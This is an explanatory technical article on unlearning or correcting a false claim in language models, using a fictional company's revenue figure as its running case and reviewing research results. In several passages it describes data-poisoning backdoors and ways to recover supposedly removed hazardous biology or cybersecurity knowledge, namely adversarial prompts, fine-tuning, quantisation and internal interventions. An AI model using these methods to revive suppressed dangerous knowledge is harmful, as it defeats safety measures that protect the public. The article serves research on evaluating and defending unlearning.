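Developers usually combine these methods with ordinary training on a retain set, which is text the model should still predict well. Gradient ascent combined with this training is called gradient difference. Lu and Koehn used it to remove false news stories across languages.

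### How NPO slows itself down

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a modified form of gradient ascent that Zhang and colleagues designed to prevent collapse. It compares the altered model's probability for the false text with the original model's:

> *r* = *p*(new)(*y* given *x*) / *p*(old)(*y* given *x*)
>
> L(NPO) = (2/β) × average of log(1 + *r*^β)

The ratio *r* starts at 1 and shrinks as the model forgets. The developer chooses β, a positive number. The loss cannot fall below zero, which it approaches as *r* does. Because the original model's probability is fixed, differentiating the loss gives the same push as gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

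> weight = 2*r*^β / (1 + *r*^β)

The table shows this weight for a model that originally gave "$4.2 billion" a probability of 90%.

| Probability of the false figure | *r* | NPO weight, β = 1 | NPO weight, β = 0.1 | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 45% | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 9% | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 0.9% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 1 |
| 0.09% | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.67 | 1 |

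With β = 1, the push has lost 98% of its relative strength by the time the probability of the false figure has fallen to 0.9%. Each example has its own weight, so a page the model has already forgotten has almost no further effect on it, while a page that still brings out the figure continues to change it. This limits the damage to everything else the model has learned.

A small β reduces the weight much less, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. But *y* can be a whole answer, whose probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the probability of each token in a 30-token answer halves, *r* falls to about one in a billion, and even with β = 0.1 the weight drops to 0.22.

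Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simple two-class model, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while negative preference optimization (NPO) moves them far more slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

The researchers then tested NPO on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A model trained on all the authors had to forget some of them and become statistically hard to distinguish from one trained only on the rest. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, NPO with a retain set was the only method that passed this test while keeping most of the model's general ability. After the researchers adjusted the balance between forgetting and retaining, it also passed when the model had to forget 50% or 90% of the authors.

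Adding the retain set improved both forgetting and general ability, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain set preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the content. The model then writes fluent sentences with wrong details. This is a good result for an invented author, because a model that had never read about the author would also have to guess, but a fluent sentence that gives the wrong revenue for Norvane is a new false claim.

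### Whether the true answer comes back

In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model that forgets a falsehood also recovers the truth. They collected 1,051 facts about 50 famous people, such as Nelson Mandela's place of birth. Llama 3 8B, the model they started from, got 65.8% of these facts right. They then had GPT-4 write 3,000 passages, each containing five false claims about one of these people. Each false claim appeared about 60 times.

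The researchers trained the model on these passages and then applied an unlearning method (gradient ascent, the KL method or NPO). For unlearning, they used the false passages and a retain set of general web text, but no corrections. To score a model, they sampled three answers to each question and had GPT-3.5 judge whether most of them were right. They also made six versions of the passages, varying how many correct facts about unrelated subjects, such as countries or historical places, GPT-4 mixed in with the false ones.

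| Unrelated facts per passage | After false training | After gradient ascent | After KL | After NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.5% | 49.3% | 62.1% | 63.1% |
| 1 | 50.7% | 42.2% | 45.2% | 64.9% |
| 2 | 49.4% | 32.7% | 41.8% | 62.8% |
| 3 | 50.4% | 34.9% | 47.5% | 64.0% |
| 4 | 45.7% | 35.3% | 42.0% | 63.4% |
| 5 | 44.5% | 38.0% | 44.7% | 63.9% |

Gradient ascent left all six versions of the model performing worse than they had after training on the false claims. The KL-based method improved two versions slightly and made the other four worse. Negative preference optimization (NPO) brought the accuracy of all six to within about three points of the original model's.

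The three methods removed false answers at similar rates but differed in how often they restored the correct ones, so anyone who checked only whether the false answer was gone would have rated them almost equally. Rezaei and colleagues looked at the facts that the original model got right and the corrupted one got wrong, using the version with four unrelated facts. Gradient ascent changed the corrupted model's answer in 88% of these cases, KL in 89% and NPO in 94%. But the new answer was correct in only 21% of cases after gradient ascent and 39% after KL, compared with 73% after NPO.

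Gradient ascent and KL also damaged answers that training on false claims had not affected. Of the facts that the corrupted model still got right, 32% were wrong after gradient ascent, 26% after KL and 4% after NPO.

The models' probabilities support the same conclusion. Gradient ascent and NPO both lowered the probability of the false answers to about its original level. With NPO, the probability of the true answers rose again, while gradient ascent instead raised the probability of other plausible answers.

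### Why confidence matters

A little arithmetic shows why removing a false answer sometimes brings back the true one. Suppose a procedure lowers the model's score for the false answer and changes nothing else. All the other answers keep their proportions to one another, so each of them becomes

> new probability = old probability × (1 − new probability of the false answer) / (1 − old probability of the false answer)

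If the probability of the false answer falls from 85% to 1%, every other answer becomes 6.6 times as likely. A true answer that had 14% rises to 92%, and one that had 0.5% rises to about 3%. The true answer becomes the most likely one if it was already well ahead of the other alternatives. Otherwise, most of the probability goes to other wrong answers.

Real procedures for removing a false claim also disturb the model's other answers, because all the answers depend on the same weights. Even so, in RESTOR, NPO was more likely to restore the kinds of fact that the original model had recalled well, such as a person's citizenship or languages. It mostly failed to restore awards and causes of death, which the original model had recalled less reliably.

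Unrelated text made the false training more damaging, perhaps because the passages became longer and more varied. It also made gradient ascent and KL less effective. When Rezaei and colleagues gave the methods only passages of false facts, accuracy in the four-fact version rose from 42.0% to 57.7% after KL and from 35.3% to 47.5% after gradient ascent, but fell slightly after NPO, from 63.4% to 60.5%. Gradient ascent and KL probably improved because they treat every sentence in a document as something to unlearn, including the true ones. A developer who uses either method on Norvane should therefore supply only the sentences that contain the false figure rather than whole pages.

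No method repaired a more general kind of corruption. The researchers took passages from Wikipedia and replaced common names with the names of five of the famous people, so that a statement about some John became a statement about Nelson Mandela. Accuracy on those five people fell from 67.3% to 30.9%, and was still between 28% and 32% after unlearning. The false passages did not replace each right answer with a particular wrong one, so there was no specific answer to suppress.

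RESTOR probably makes recovery look easier than it would be for a claim learned in pretraining. The model learned the true facts first and was then trained on the false ones in a single late block. Training on the false facts and unlearning them also adjusted the same small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA), whereas a claim from pretraining can involve any of a model's weights. Rezaei and colleagues chose the settings for each method by checking accuracy on 10% of the facts, which requires knowing some of the right answers. Existing unlearning methods also recovered much less of the lost accuracy in *Revisiting the Past*.

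### Poisoned data and false climate claims

Two studies from 2024 reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether unlearning can remove bad data. *Unlearning Climate Misinformation in Large Language Models* (Fore, Singh and colleagues, May) reported that it could be effective. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (June) concluded that it does not remove the effects of deliberately corrupted training data.

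Fore and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on false claims about climate change. They then tried to repair it by unlearning the false claims, by fine-tuning it on true ones, or by leaving the weights alone and using retrieval to supply true claims with each question. They used GPT-4 Turbo to compare the models' answers with reference answers. It could also label an answer as merely different, so the first two columns do not add up to 100%.

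| Model | Agrees with true claims | Contradicts true claims | Agrees with false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 6% | 11% |
| After false training | 31% | 42% | 38% |
| Gradient ascent | 24% | 45% | 26% |
| Gradient difference | 41% | 11% | 17% |
| Fine-tuning on true claims | 59% | 18% | 22% |
| Retrieval of true claims | 59% | 23% | 26% |

Gradient difference was the best method for stopping the model from stating falsehoods, but it restored only about a third of the lost agreement with true claims. Fine-tuning on true claims restored nearly all of it but left more false answers than gradient difference did. Gradient ascent alone reduced agreement with the false claims but made the model contradict true ones slightly more often. As in RESTOR, removing false claims did not necessarily restore true ones.

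*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* describes tests of seven unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. One attack made an image classifier mislabel a chosen picture, and another lowered its overall accuracy. A third made a language model assign a chosen sentiment to any text containing a particular word, such as "Disney". None of the methods could undo all the attacks, even with fairly generous computing power, and which methods worked depended on the task. An incomplete forget set cannot explain these failures, because each method received every poisoned example.

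The paper also introduces a test that can detect leftover influence even when it has no visible effect on the model's behavior. The researchers added random noise to some training examples and recorded it. After unlearning, they measured how strongly the model's response to each original example lined up with the noise they had added to it. If the model retains no trace of the noisy examples, the average should be close to zero.

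Neither the kind of model nor the choice of method explains the disagreement well. Both studies included language models. Gradient ascent did badly in both, and one of the seven methods, NegGrad+, is gradient difference with an adjustable balance between its two parts.

The kind of claim explains more of the difference between the climate and poisoning results. A false climate claim is visibly wrong, and making the model less likely to repeat it directly addresses the problem. In several of the poisoning attacks, each altered example looked harmless to a person, and the damage appeared on some other input that was not in the forget set. Making the model worse at the altered examples does not necessarily repair that damage. Fore and colleagues suggest that the climate model could also "fall back to" what it had learned about the climate in pretraining.

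Much of the remaining difference between the studies' results comes from how they measured success. The poisoning study tested whether a model behaved as if it had never trained on the bad examples. The repaired climate model also fails that test, since it agreed with true claims 41% of the time, compared with 60% for the original model. Fore and colleagues tested whether the repaired model had become less harmful, and it clearly had.

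*CURaTE* (2026) uses a third standard, under which unlearning of false information succeeds when the model gives a refusal such as "I don't know". It uses this standard because a model can avoid one wrong answer by giving another. The choice of standard can change which method scores best, because a model that refuses would do well by this standard and badly by RESTOR's.

The ranking of methods also varies between benchmarks. *OFFSIDE* (2025) tests how well models that handle both images and text unlearn misinformation. In one such model, a method labelled KL cut the factuality score on the forget set from 8.36 to 4.55 (lower is better), while NPO cut it only to 7.95. RESTOR would suggest the opposite ranking, although the name "KL" may cover different procedures. One benchmark is therefore not enough reason for a developer to choose NPO for Norvane.

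### When the forget set is not enough

*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) attributes the frequent failure of gradient ascent to what the forget set has in common with the rest of the data.

Making a classifier fail on the data it is meant to forget can move it away from a model retrained without that data. This is clearest when the forget set is chosen at random from a collection of photographs. A classifier retrained without those photographs would still label most of them correctly, because they resemble the ones that remain. For 1,000 random photographs, the probability that its accuracy on them differs from its accuracy on new photographs by five percentage points or more is below 1.4%. Adding a retain set does not always help. In a simple mathematical model with overlapping data, gradient ascent can still move the model in the opposite direction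 from retraining, in which case leaving it unchanged would be better.

In experiments on image classifiers, most unlearning runs either changed the model very little or broke it. Some runs forgot ten random photographs, but only with the right learning rate and when stopped at the right moment. The researchers could identify these runs only by comparing them with retrained models, which a developer who uses unlearning does not have.

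Norvane's false pages are not a random sample, so a model retrained without them should assign a lower probability to "$4.2 billion". But it would still predict almost everything else on those pages, including the company's name and the usual phrases of an earnings report. In a 500-token article, perhaps five tokens carry the false figure. Gradient ascent on the whole article wrongly makes the other 495 less likely too.

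*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves that no unlearning algorithm that uses only the trained model and the forget set (the data to be removed) can always match retraining without that data. For example, a program that keeps only the smallest number in a list stores 3 for both the list 3, 5, 9 and the list 3, 8, 9. If the 3 must be forgotten, retraining would give 5 for the first list and 8 for the second, but the program can't determine which is right because it didn't store the other numbers.

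Removing a false claim depends on whether the model has kept enough information about the remaining data. For certain simple learners, Radić and colleagues calculate that a model able to handle requests to delete up to *m* examples must store an amount of information that grows in proportion to *m*, far more than ordinary training would keep. Their proofs concern guarantees for every possible dataset and request, so they do not rule out success in a particular case. A large language model stores a great deal of information that rarely appears in its output, which is presumably how NPO could restore facts in RESTOR without being given them.

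For Norvane, the outcome depends on when the model's training data ended. If the data ended before the restatement, they don't contain the $3.1 billion figure, and a procedure that uses only the false pages can make the model produce it only by chance. If the data include the 250 pages with the correct figure, $3.1 billion may be the model's second most likely answer, and lowering the false figure's probability could make $3.1 billion the most likely.

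### Writing in the correct figure

The developer in the Norvane case does know the right answer, which makes knowledge editing possible. Several editing methods treat part of a layer as a memory that returns a stored value when it receives a key. In this picture, the key *k* is the pattern of activity that "Norvane Freight" produces, and the value leads the model towards "$4.2 billion". The method ROME works out a value *v* that would lead to "$3.1 billion" instead, then makes a small change to the layer's weights *W* so that

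> *W*(new) × *k* = *v*

MEMIT makes many such changes at once. AlphaEdit restricts the change to directions that should not affect the values the layer returns for other keys. GRACE and WISE put the new answers in a separate store and use it when a question resembles an edited one. This leaves the old figure in the original weights, so the model can still give it if a question fails to trigger the store.

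In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used these editing methods to replace answers with a refusal, and compared the results with gradient-based unlearning. They tried to make Llama 2 7B forget 40 facts it had learned in pretraining while keeping others from the same set. They scored each reply from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the right answer.

| Method | Overlap on facts to forget (lower is better) | Overlap on facts to keep (higher is better) |
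|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 |

Gradient ascent and ROME left the model unable to answer anything. AlphaEdit gave the best balance here, but not on invented contracts that the model had recently learned through fine-tuning, where its overlap on the facts to keep was only 0.25, compared with 0.80 for gradient difference. Norvane's revenue figure came from pretraining, which favours AlphaEdit. ROME's collapse is also less worrying in this case, because correcting one company's revenue takes only a few edits, and Li and colleagues note that ROME performs poorly over long sequences of them.

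These scores measure how well a model stops giving an answer, but not how well it adopts a better one. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) calls for further safeguards before developers use editing for unlearning. A larger reason for doubt is that claims planted by AlphaEdit in *Believe It or Not* mostly failed to carry over into related tasks. A correction could fail the same way. The edited model might answer "$3.1 billion" when asked for Norvane's revenue but still calculate a profit margin of 5.0% from the old figure.

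The other way to use the correct figure is to train the model on true statements. Tian and Rizoiu had found that this restored true capitals in answers to direct questions, and they also tested whether it repaired decisions that depend on those capitals. In their game, a fixed rule picks one of eight cities as a country's capital, using only the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities.

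In one version of the experiment, false statements replaced the true ones in the training text. After correction, the models preferred the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons, but the rule picked the right city in only 10.8% of games, below the 12.5% expected from choosing at random. The figure was 88.4% for models that received the same correction without first being trained on the false statements, and 82.7% for corrected models whose training text had included both the false statements and the true ones.

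The two rounds of narrow training seem to have damaged the models' ability to use the facts at all. The rule picked the false capital in only 25 of 825 games, too few to conclude that the false capitals had survived the correction, and the models' yes-or-no answers had become little better than random. The result comes from three runs of one model, and in other models the correction did similar damage even without false training beforehand. This damage is a good reason to mix ordinary text into any correction and to test models on tasks that use the facts as well as on direct questions.

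| Method | What the developer needs | Probable answer about Norvane's revenue | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | False pages | Another wrong figure, or gibberish | Loss of general ability |
| NPO with a retain set | False pages and text to keep | $3.1 billion if the model has learned it, otherwise a guess | A new false figure |
| Editing | Correct figure | $3.1 billion | Old figure still affects margins and rankings |
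| Training on true statements | Many documents with the correct figure | $3.1 billion | Answer improves but related tasks do not |

Unlearning alone is the wrong tool for Norvane, because its best outcome depends on what the model happens to have kept. An edit is quick and may be enough for a product that only looks up revenue figures. If the model has to analyse the company, training on true documents is more promising, provided the documents vary in the way O'Neill and colleagues found useful and include the margins and rankings that follow from the correct revenue. The developer could add NPO on the isolated false sentences, in every language the model may have learned them in, but should leave out any sentence that also gives the correct figure. In the climate experiment, training on true statements was better at restoring right answers, and unlearning was better at removing wrong ones.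 The two methods may therefore complement each other, but Fore and colleagues tested them only separately.

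## Testing whether the claim is gone

After training the model on true statements about Norvane, the developer might ask for the company's revenue and get the right figure, $3.1 billion. This shows that the model can answer correctly when the question is asked with one wording in one language. The false figure may still appear in reply to another wording, in a calculation, or after further training.

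### What a clean answer can hide

A model can stop giving a false figure but still retain it. It may have learned to refuse, as the computer scientist Shi Zenglin points out in an interview with 王 (2026), *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？*. Refusal is probably not the usual explanation, though. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* looked for an internal signal behind refusals in models treated with six unlearning methods, and found a clean signal in only one model.

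A model may also stop disclosing a claim because unlearning has broken it. After Shi's team applied an existing unlearning method, they asked the model which city a person lived in, and it output one word repeatedly. It output the same word when asked the colour of somebody's hair in a photograph. A test that only counts disclosures would give this model an excellent score.

Answer format and random sampling can also affect whether a claim seems to be gone. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) found that some unlearned models scored badly on multiple-choice questions because their answers had the wrong format. *REBEL* (2026) cites earlier work in which forgotten knowledge reappeared under random sampling even though the model's most likely answer didn't reveal it.

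A direct question also names its subject, and unlearning may suppress only what the model associates with that name. *ShadowBench* (2026) tested associations that a question can reach without the name. In Qwen3-8B, three unlearning methods cut accuracy on these associations from 100% to between 58% and 69%. Accuracy on knowledge the model should have kept also fell, to between 74% and 77%, so part of the apparent forgetting was probably general damage. In Llama 3 8B, the same methods cut accuracy on the associations to 40% or less, but accuracy on the knowledge it should have kept fell to about half or lower. For Norvane, a comparable test would ask about "the freight company that restated its accounts after a fraud".

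### Near-perfect scores and high recovery rates

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, measured how far standard scores can mislead in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on TOFU's 200 invented authors, then applied six unlearning methods. Four changed the weights, and two altered only the model's input. Microsoft Research summarises the study in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026).

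The main standard score Gupta and colleagues used, Forget Quality, is the p-value of a test that compares the unlearned model with one trained without the forgotten authors. A score near 1 means the test found no clear difference. The two methods that altered only the input scored 0.27 and 0.41 when the model had to forget two authors, and less than 0.01 when it had to forget 20. The other four methods did much better, so they tried to recover the forgotten information from those models with eight kinds of adversarial prompt. An automatic judge rated each reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the right answer it revealed, and a rating above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

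| Method | Forget Quality, two authors | Average recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | Not applicable | 87.5% |

The near-perfect scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because forgetting two authors involves only 40 questions, and a statistical test on so few can easily miss a real difference. The difference in sample size may also explain part of the decline in the two input-based methods, since the test used 400 questions when the model had to forget 20 authors.

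The recovery rates need just as much care. One answer that the researchers recovered was that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anybody could guess from the name. Another was that he had won the Prix Goncourt, in almost exactly the words of the reference answer, which is very hard to guess. Without the recovery rate for a model that never trained on these authors, nobody can separate the two kinds of success. The quantity that matters is

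> share of the effect that remains = (rate after unlearning − rate for a never-trained model) / (rate before unlearning − rate for a never-trained model)

If a model never trained on the material would score 10%, then 81% of the effect remained after NPO, but if it would score 70%, only 16% remained. The paper doesn't report that score. The word-for-word recoveries make the lower score more plausible, but they come from a handful of published examples.

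The judge also made mistakes. One of the researchers checked ten replies by hand and agreed with the judge on seven. The judge missed one of six real disclosures and flagged two of the four replies that disclosed nothing. In one of the two it wrongly flagged, the model described an author's parents as an architect and a journalist when they were a florist and a game developer. Across all 1,280 replies, the judge's ratings closely tracked the number of words each reply shared with the reference answer, but a reply can copy the form of an answer and still get the facts wrong.

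When each type of prompt was used alone, recovery rates ranged from 45% to 95%. A question whose answer leaked under one unlearning method was not much more likely to leak under another, with correlations between methods of −0.02 to 0.29. A developer who changes methods therefore cannot test only the questions that failed under the old one.

Gupta and colleagues also asked the four models the 40 questions in seven other languages, without adversarial wording. Of 1,116 replies, 33 (about 3%) counted as leaks. The rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. A reply counted as a leak if its wording overlapped enough with the reference answer, so these figures can't be compared directly with the recovery rates. A correct reply in Arabic would score almost nothing against an English reference. Lu and Koehn, who counted false answers in each language, found much larger differences.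 *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) also concludes that changing only the language can change whether a model appears to have forgotten, though it studied mainly one method and fictional facts. It recommends listing the routes tested with every claim of forgetting, which is sensible advice for Norvane too.

### Comparing probabilities instead of answers

Someone with access to a model's weights can see the probabilities of several answers, even ones the model never writes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

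新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a press report on the study, describes a test with 1,987 multiple-choice questions. When the models had to choose a letter, some scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

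Experiments that changed the models internally support the same conclusion. In some models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made suppressed answers rank first again, but the restored neurons may have brought back some of the knowledge themselves. A second experiment avoided this problem by removing a change without adding anything. Unlearning had shifted the models' internal activity on cybersecurity questions in one overall direction, and the researchers removed that shift. For two methods, the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%.

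Nine of the 23 models did not meet the standard, so the result doesn't show that every method hides knowledge. A model that never learned the subject would also rank some right answers first, by luck or from clues in the wording.

The Norvane developer can run the same kind of check on the false figure, $4.2 billion, by comparing its probability with those of nearby amounts that no page about the company ever gave, such as $4.1 billion and $4.3 billion. If the repaired model assigns a probability of 90% to $3.1 billion, 3% to $4.2 billion and 0.1% to each nearby amount, the false figure would rarely appear in an answer. But it would still be 30 times as likely as either nearby amount, and the most likely explanation is that a trace of the false pages remains.

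### Return after harmless training

Such a trace matters because companies often fine-tune models on their own documents. A bank might train the repaired model on its credit memos, none of which mention Norvane, and find that the model gives the $4.2 billion figure again.

Fine-tuning has restored other kinds of unlearned knowledge. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Łucki and co-workers on a model that had unlearned hazardous biology. The model answered 64.4% of questions on the subject correctly before unlearning, 29.9% afterward, and 62.4% after fine-tuning on only five examples of text it was supposed to keep. *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, by Tian and Zhou, also describes methods that lower the probability of unwanted text, which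 include gradient ascent and NPO, as vulnerable to fine-tuning on unrelated, safe data.

Training a model on some forgotten facts can bring back others. In another 2024 experiment, which 新智元 recounts, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts they had forgotten. They then tested the models on other forgotten facts of the same kind that could not be deduced from the first set, and accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. For Norvane, the equivalent would be a developer removing false figures for 50 companies and a client then training the model on old reports about ten of them. The other 40 false figures might return.

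*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) suggests that standard unlearning may create one shared mechanism that suppresses everything in the forget set, so training that disables it for some facts disables it for all. The paper's method suppresses the facts in overlapping stages, which should leave some mechanisms intact when further training removes others. This method resisted recovery better than standard methods in every setting tested.

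Quantisation can also undo unlearning, without any new training data. It stores each weight with fewer digits so that a model takes less computing power to run. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Szyller and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which quantisation brought back forgotten information. Many developers quantise a model just before release, so a test on the full-precision version may miss information that reappears in the version customers use.

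It is unclear how much of this applies to a correction made with true statements. Encouragingly, Tian and Rizoiu found that false capitals did not return after 512,000 tokens of unrelated text. In that experiment, the true capitals had replaced the false ones, whereas the models in the biology and cybersecurity tests had nothing to replace the knowledge they had lost.

### When the test supplies the answer

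Some researchers think that tests like these make unlearning look less effective than it is. A recovered answer counts against an unlearning method only if the model contained it before the test, and a powerful enough test can itself introduce the answer.

Chen and colleagues found that one technique for extracting text from a model cannot show whether unlearning worked. The technique adds artificial inputs to a question, each a set of numbers that matches no real word, and adjusts them until the model produces a chosen text. Llama 2 needed an average of 3.0 such inputs to produce facts about the fictional authors in the TOFU dataset after training on them, and between 3.1 and 3.4 after seven different unlearning methods. But the original model, which had never trained on those authors, also needed 3.1. The researchers could even make a model produce 150 random characters with one artificial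 input, and more than 400 with ten, although no training data contained those strings.

Ordinary prompts carry less information, and there is weaker evidence that they give the model the answers. Feng and colleagues examined a 100-token prompt that Łucki's group had optimised to recover hazardous biology knowledge. A prompt of that length can hold about 1,500 bits, and recording the right answers to 55% of nearly 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430, so the prompt could in principle have contained them. However, Łucki's group had optimised it on fewer than ten questions, and it is hard to see how the answers to all the others could have got into it. In a direct experiment, Feng and colleagues used an optimised prompt to raise a model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%, but they had designed the prompt using a copy of the model that had memorised the whole test.

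Their evidence on fine-tuning is more worrying. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy also improved on the remaining questions, about authors who appeared nowhere in its training data, presumably because it had picked up patterns in how the right options were worded. If a test fine-tunes an unlearned model on 100 or more such questions, new learning could therefore look like recovered knowledge. This objection does not invalidate the five-example result in biology, where the gain was 32 percentage points, or Deeb and Roger's result, where the facts could not be deduced from one another.

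Hints have a similar effect. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) made three models unlearn well-known algorithms and then asked them to rediscover them. Without hints, the models recovered only 11 of the 20 algorithms between them. More detailed hints led to more recoveries, which is consistent with the hints supplying part of the answer. The nine failures are also decent evidence that unlearning can hold up, particularly since two of the models had solved almost all 20 problems before unlearning.

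More selective unlearning may be even harder to reverse. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)*, Sondej and Yang (2025) avoid changing the parts of a model's internal activity that many subjects share. They report that their method reduced accuracy, measured after attempted recovery, by more than 30 times as much as an earlier method did. The ratio may be this high partly because the earlier method achieved so little. *Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, by contrast, raises the suspicion that robust removal after training may be impossible, or at least impractical. Neither work includes a test on a false claim scattered through pretraining data.

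### Secrets and false claims need different tests

Most of these tests come from privacy and security research, where somebody wants the information and a single disclosure can do harm. Anyone can find Norvane's old revenue figure on 1,000 web pages, so the danger is instead that a model gives it to an analyst who is not looking for it. For Norvane, the most important measure is how often ordinary questions produce the false figure, and a 75% recovery rate under adversarial prompts does not measure that.

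Some findings from security research still apply because ordinary users also fine-tune models, ask leading questions and paste in old documents, without meaning to recover the claim. Recovery by fine-tuning is probably the most relevant finding, since it can happen without anybody asking about Norvane. The artificial inputs that Chen and colleagues studied are the least relevant, since no ordinary user would produce them.

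Success also means something different for a false claim than for a secret. Refusing to answer is enough to protect a secret, but a model that refuses to give Norvane's revenue still hasn't supplied the correct figure. The best answer may well include the false figure, which would never be acceptable with a secret: "The company first reported $4.2 billion and later restated it to $3.1 billion." A search for "4.2" would count this answer as a failure. The test has to check whether the model presents the false figure as correct, which usually takes a human reader or another model.

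False claims are in one respect easier to test than true ones. A model can often work out a true fact it was supposed to forget, such as the birthplace of someone called Al-Kuwaiti, but it can't deduce a fraudulent revenue figure from true information. If the repaired model keeps giving exactly $4.2 billion, and doesn't give that figure for made-up companies, the false pages are the likely source.

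### A test plan for the Norvane figure

The developer should write the test before the repair and keep its questions out of the training data. Otherwise the model may learn to pass the test but still repeat the claim elsewhere. The developer should ask each question in a new session, with search and memory off.

| Test | Example | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | Questions, unfinished sentences and requests for a company profile, with no figure in the prompt | The model gives $4.2 billion as the revenue |
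| Leading questions | "Why did Norvane's revenue reach $4.2 billion?" | The model accepts the figure |
| Languages | All the languages of the false pages, and several others | The model gives the figure in any notation, such as "4,2 Mrd." |
| Multi-step questions | Is Norvane larger than a rival with revenue of $3.8 billion? | The model ranks Norvane higher more often than a control model does |
| Silent use | A profit margin based on operating profit of $210 million | The model calculates 5.0%, not 6.8% |
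| Control questions | Norvane's other facts, other freight companies, general accounting | The answer is wrong, incoherent or a refusal |

Leading questions need a separate count, because a model that has never read about Norvane might accept the figure too.

The ranking and the silent tasks work only if the two revenue figures lead to clearly different results. A rival with revenue of $2 billion would be useless for the ranking, because Norvane is larger by either figure. The developer should also run each task with the correct revenue in the prompt. If the model still gets the margin wrong, the error is in its arithmetic.

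Results mean little without other models for comparison. Testing the unrepaired model shows whether the test can detect the false figure. If that model passes the silent tasks, the repaired model's success on them is not evidence that the repair worked. A control model that never trained on the false pages shows how often a wrong answer arises by chance. If no retrained model is available as a control, the developer may have to use an older model from before the first false page, or estimate that rate by asking the repaired model about companies that don't exist.

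The developer should repeat the whole test after each update, including fine-tuning, quantisation and a change of version. Fine-tuning a copy of the repaired model on ordinary business text that does not mention Norvane would also help show whether the figure returns. Fine-tuning the control model on the same text guards against the problem Feng and colleagues identified, because anything the text teaches should appear in both models.

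### How many clean answers are enough

After *n* clean answers, the 95% upper bound on how often the model gives the false figure is the rate *p* at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance that all *n* answers miss it, equals 5%:

> upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 300 clean answers, the upper bound on the true rate is 0.99%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 tests of this size would come out clean. Dividing 3 by the number of answers gives a good approximation of the bound.

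| False answers | Trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 13.9% |
| 0 | 59 | 5.0% |
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 300 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 300 | 2.6% |
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a bank's staff ask for Norvane's revenue 10,000 times a year, a bound of 1% still allows up to about 100 false answers.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, which is easy to get wrong. Asking ten questions 30 times each produces 300 answers, but answers to the same question tend to agree. If ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question and *m* is the number of repeats, the answers are worth roughly

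> effective number of trials = total answers / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

If each question is asked 30 times and the answers to it have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 answers give about as much information as 19 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to about 14%. The developer learns much more by asking 300 different questions once each.

The bound also applies only to the mixture of questions in the test. Suppose the false figure affects 10% of silent tasks and nothing else, and only ten of the 300 questions are silent tasks. There is a 35% chance that all ten answers are clean and the test misses the problem. Dividing the 300 questions equally among six categories gives 50 in each, for which the bound is 5.8%. Lowering the bound to 1% in every category takes 299 clean answers per category, or about 1,800 in total.

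Mistakes in grading weaken the result further. If an automatic judge catches only 80% of false answers and flags none of the 300, the bound is about 1.2%. That adjustment is small, but the developer can make it only after measuring the judge's detection rate on answers known to be false, and ten examples are too few to measure it well.

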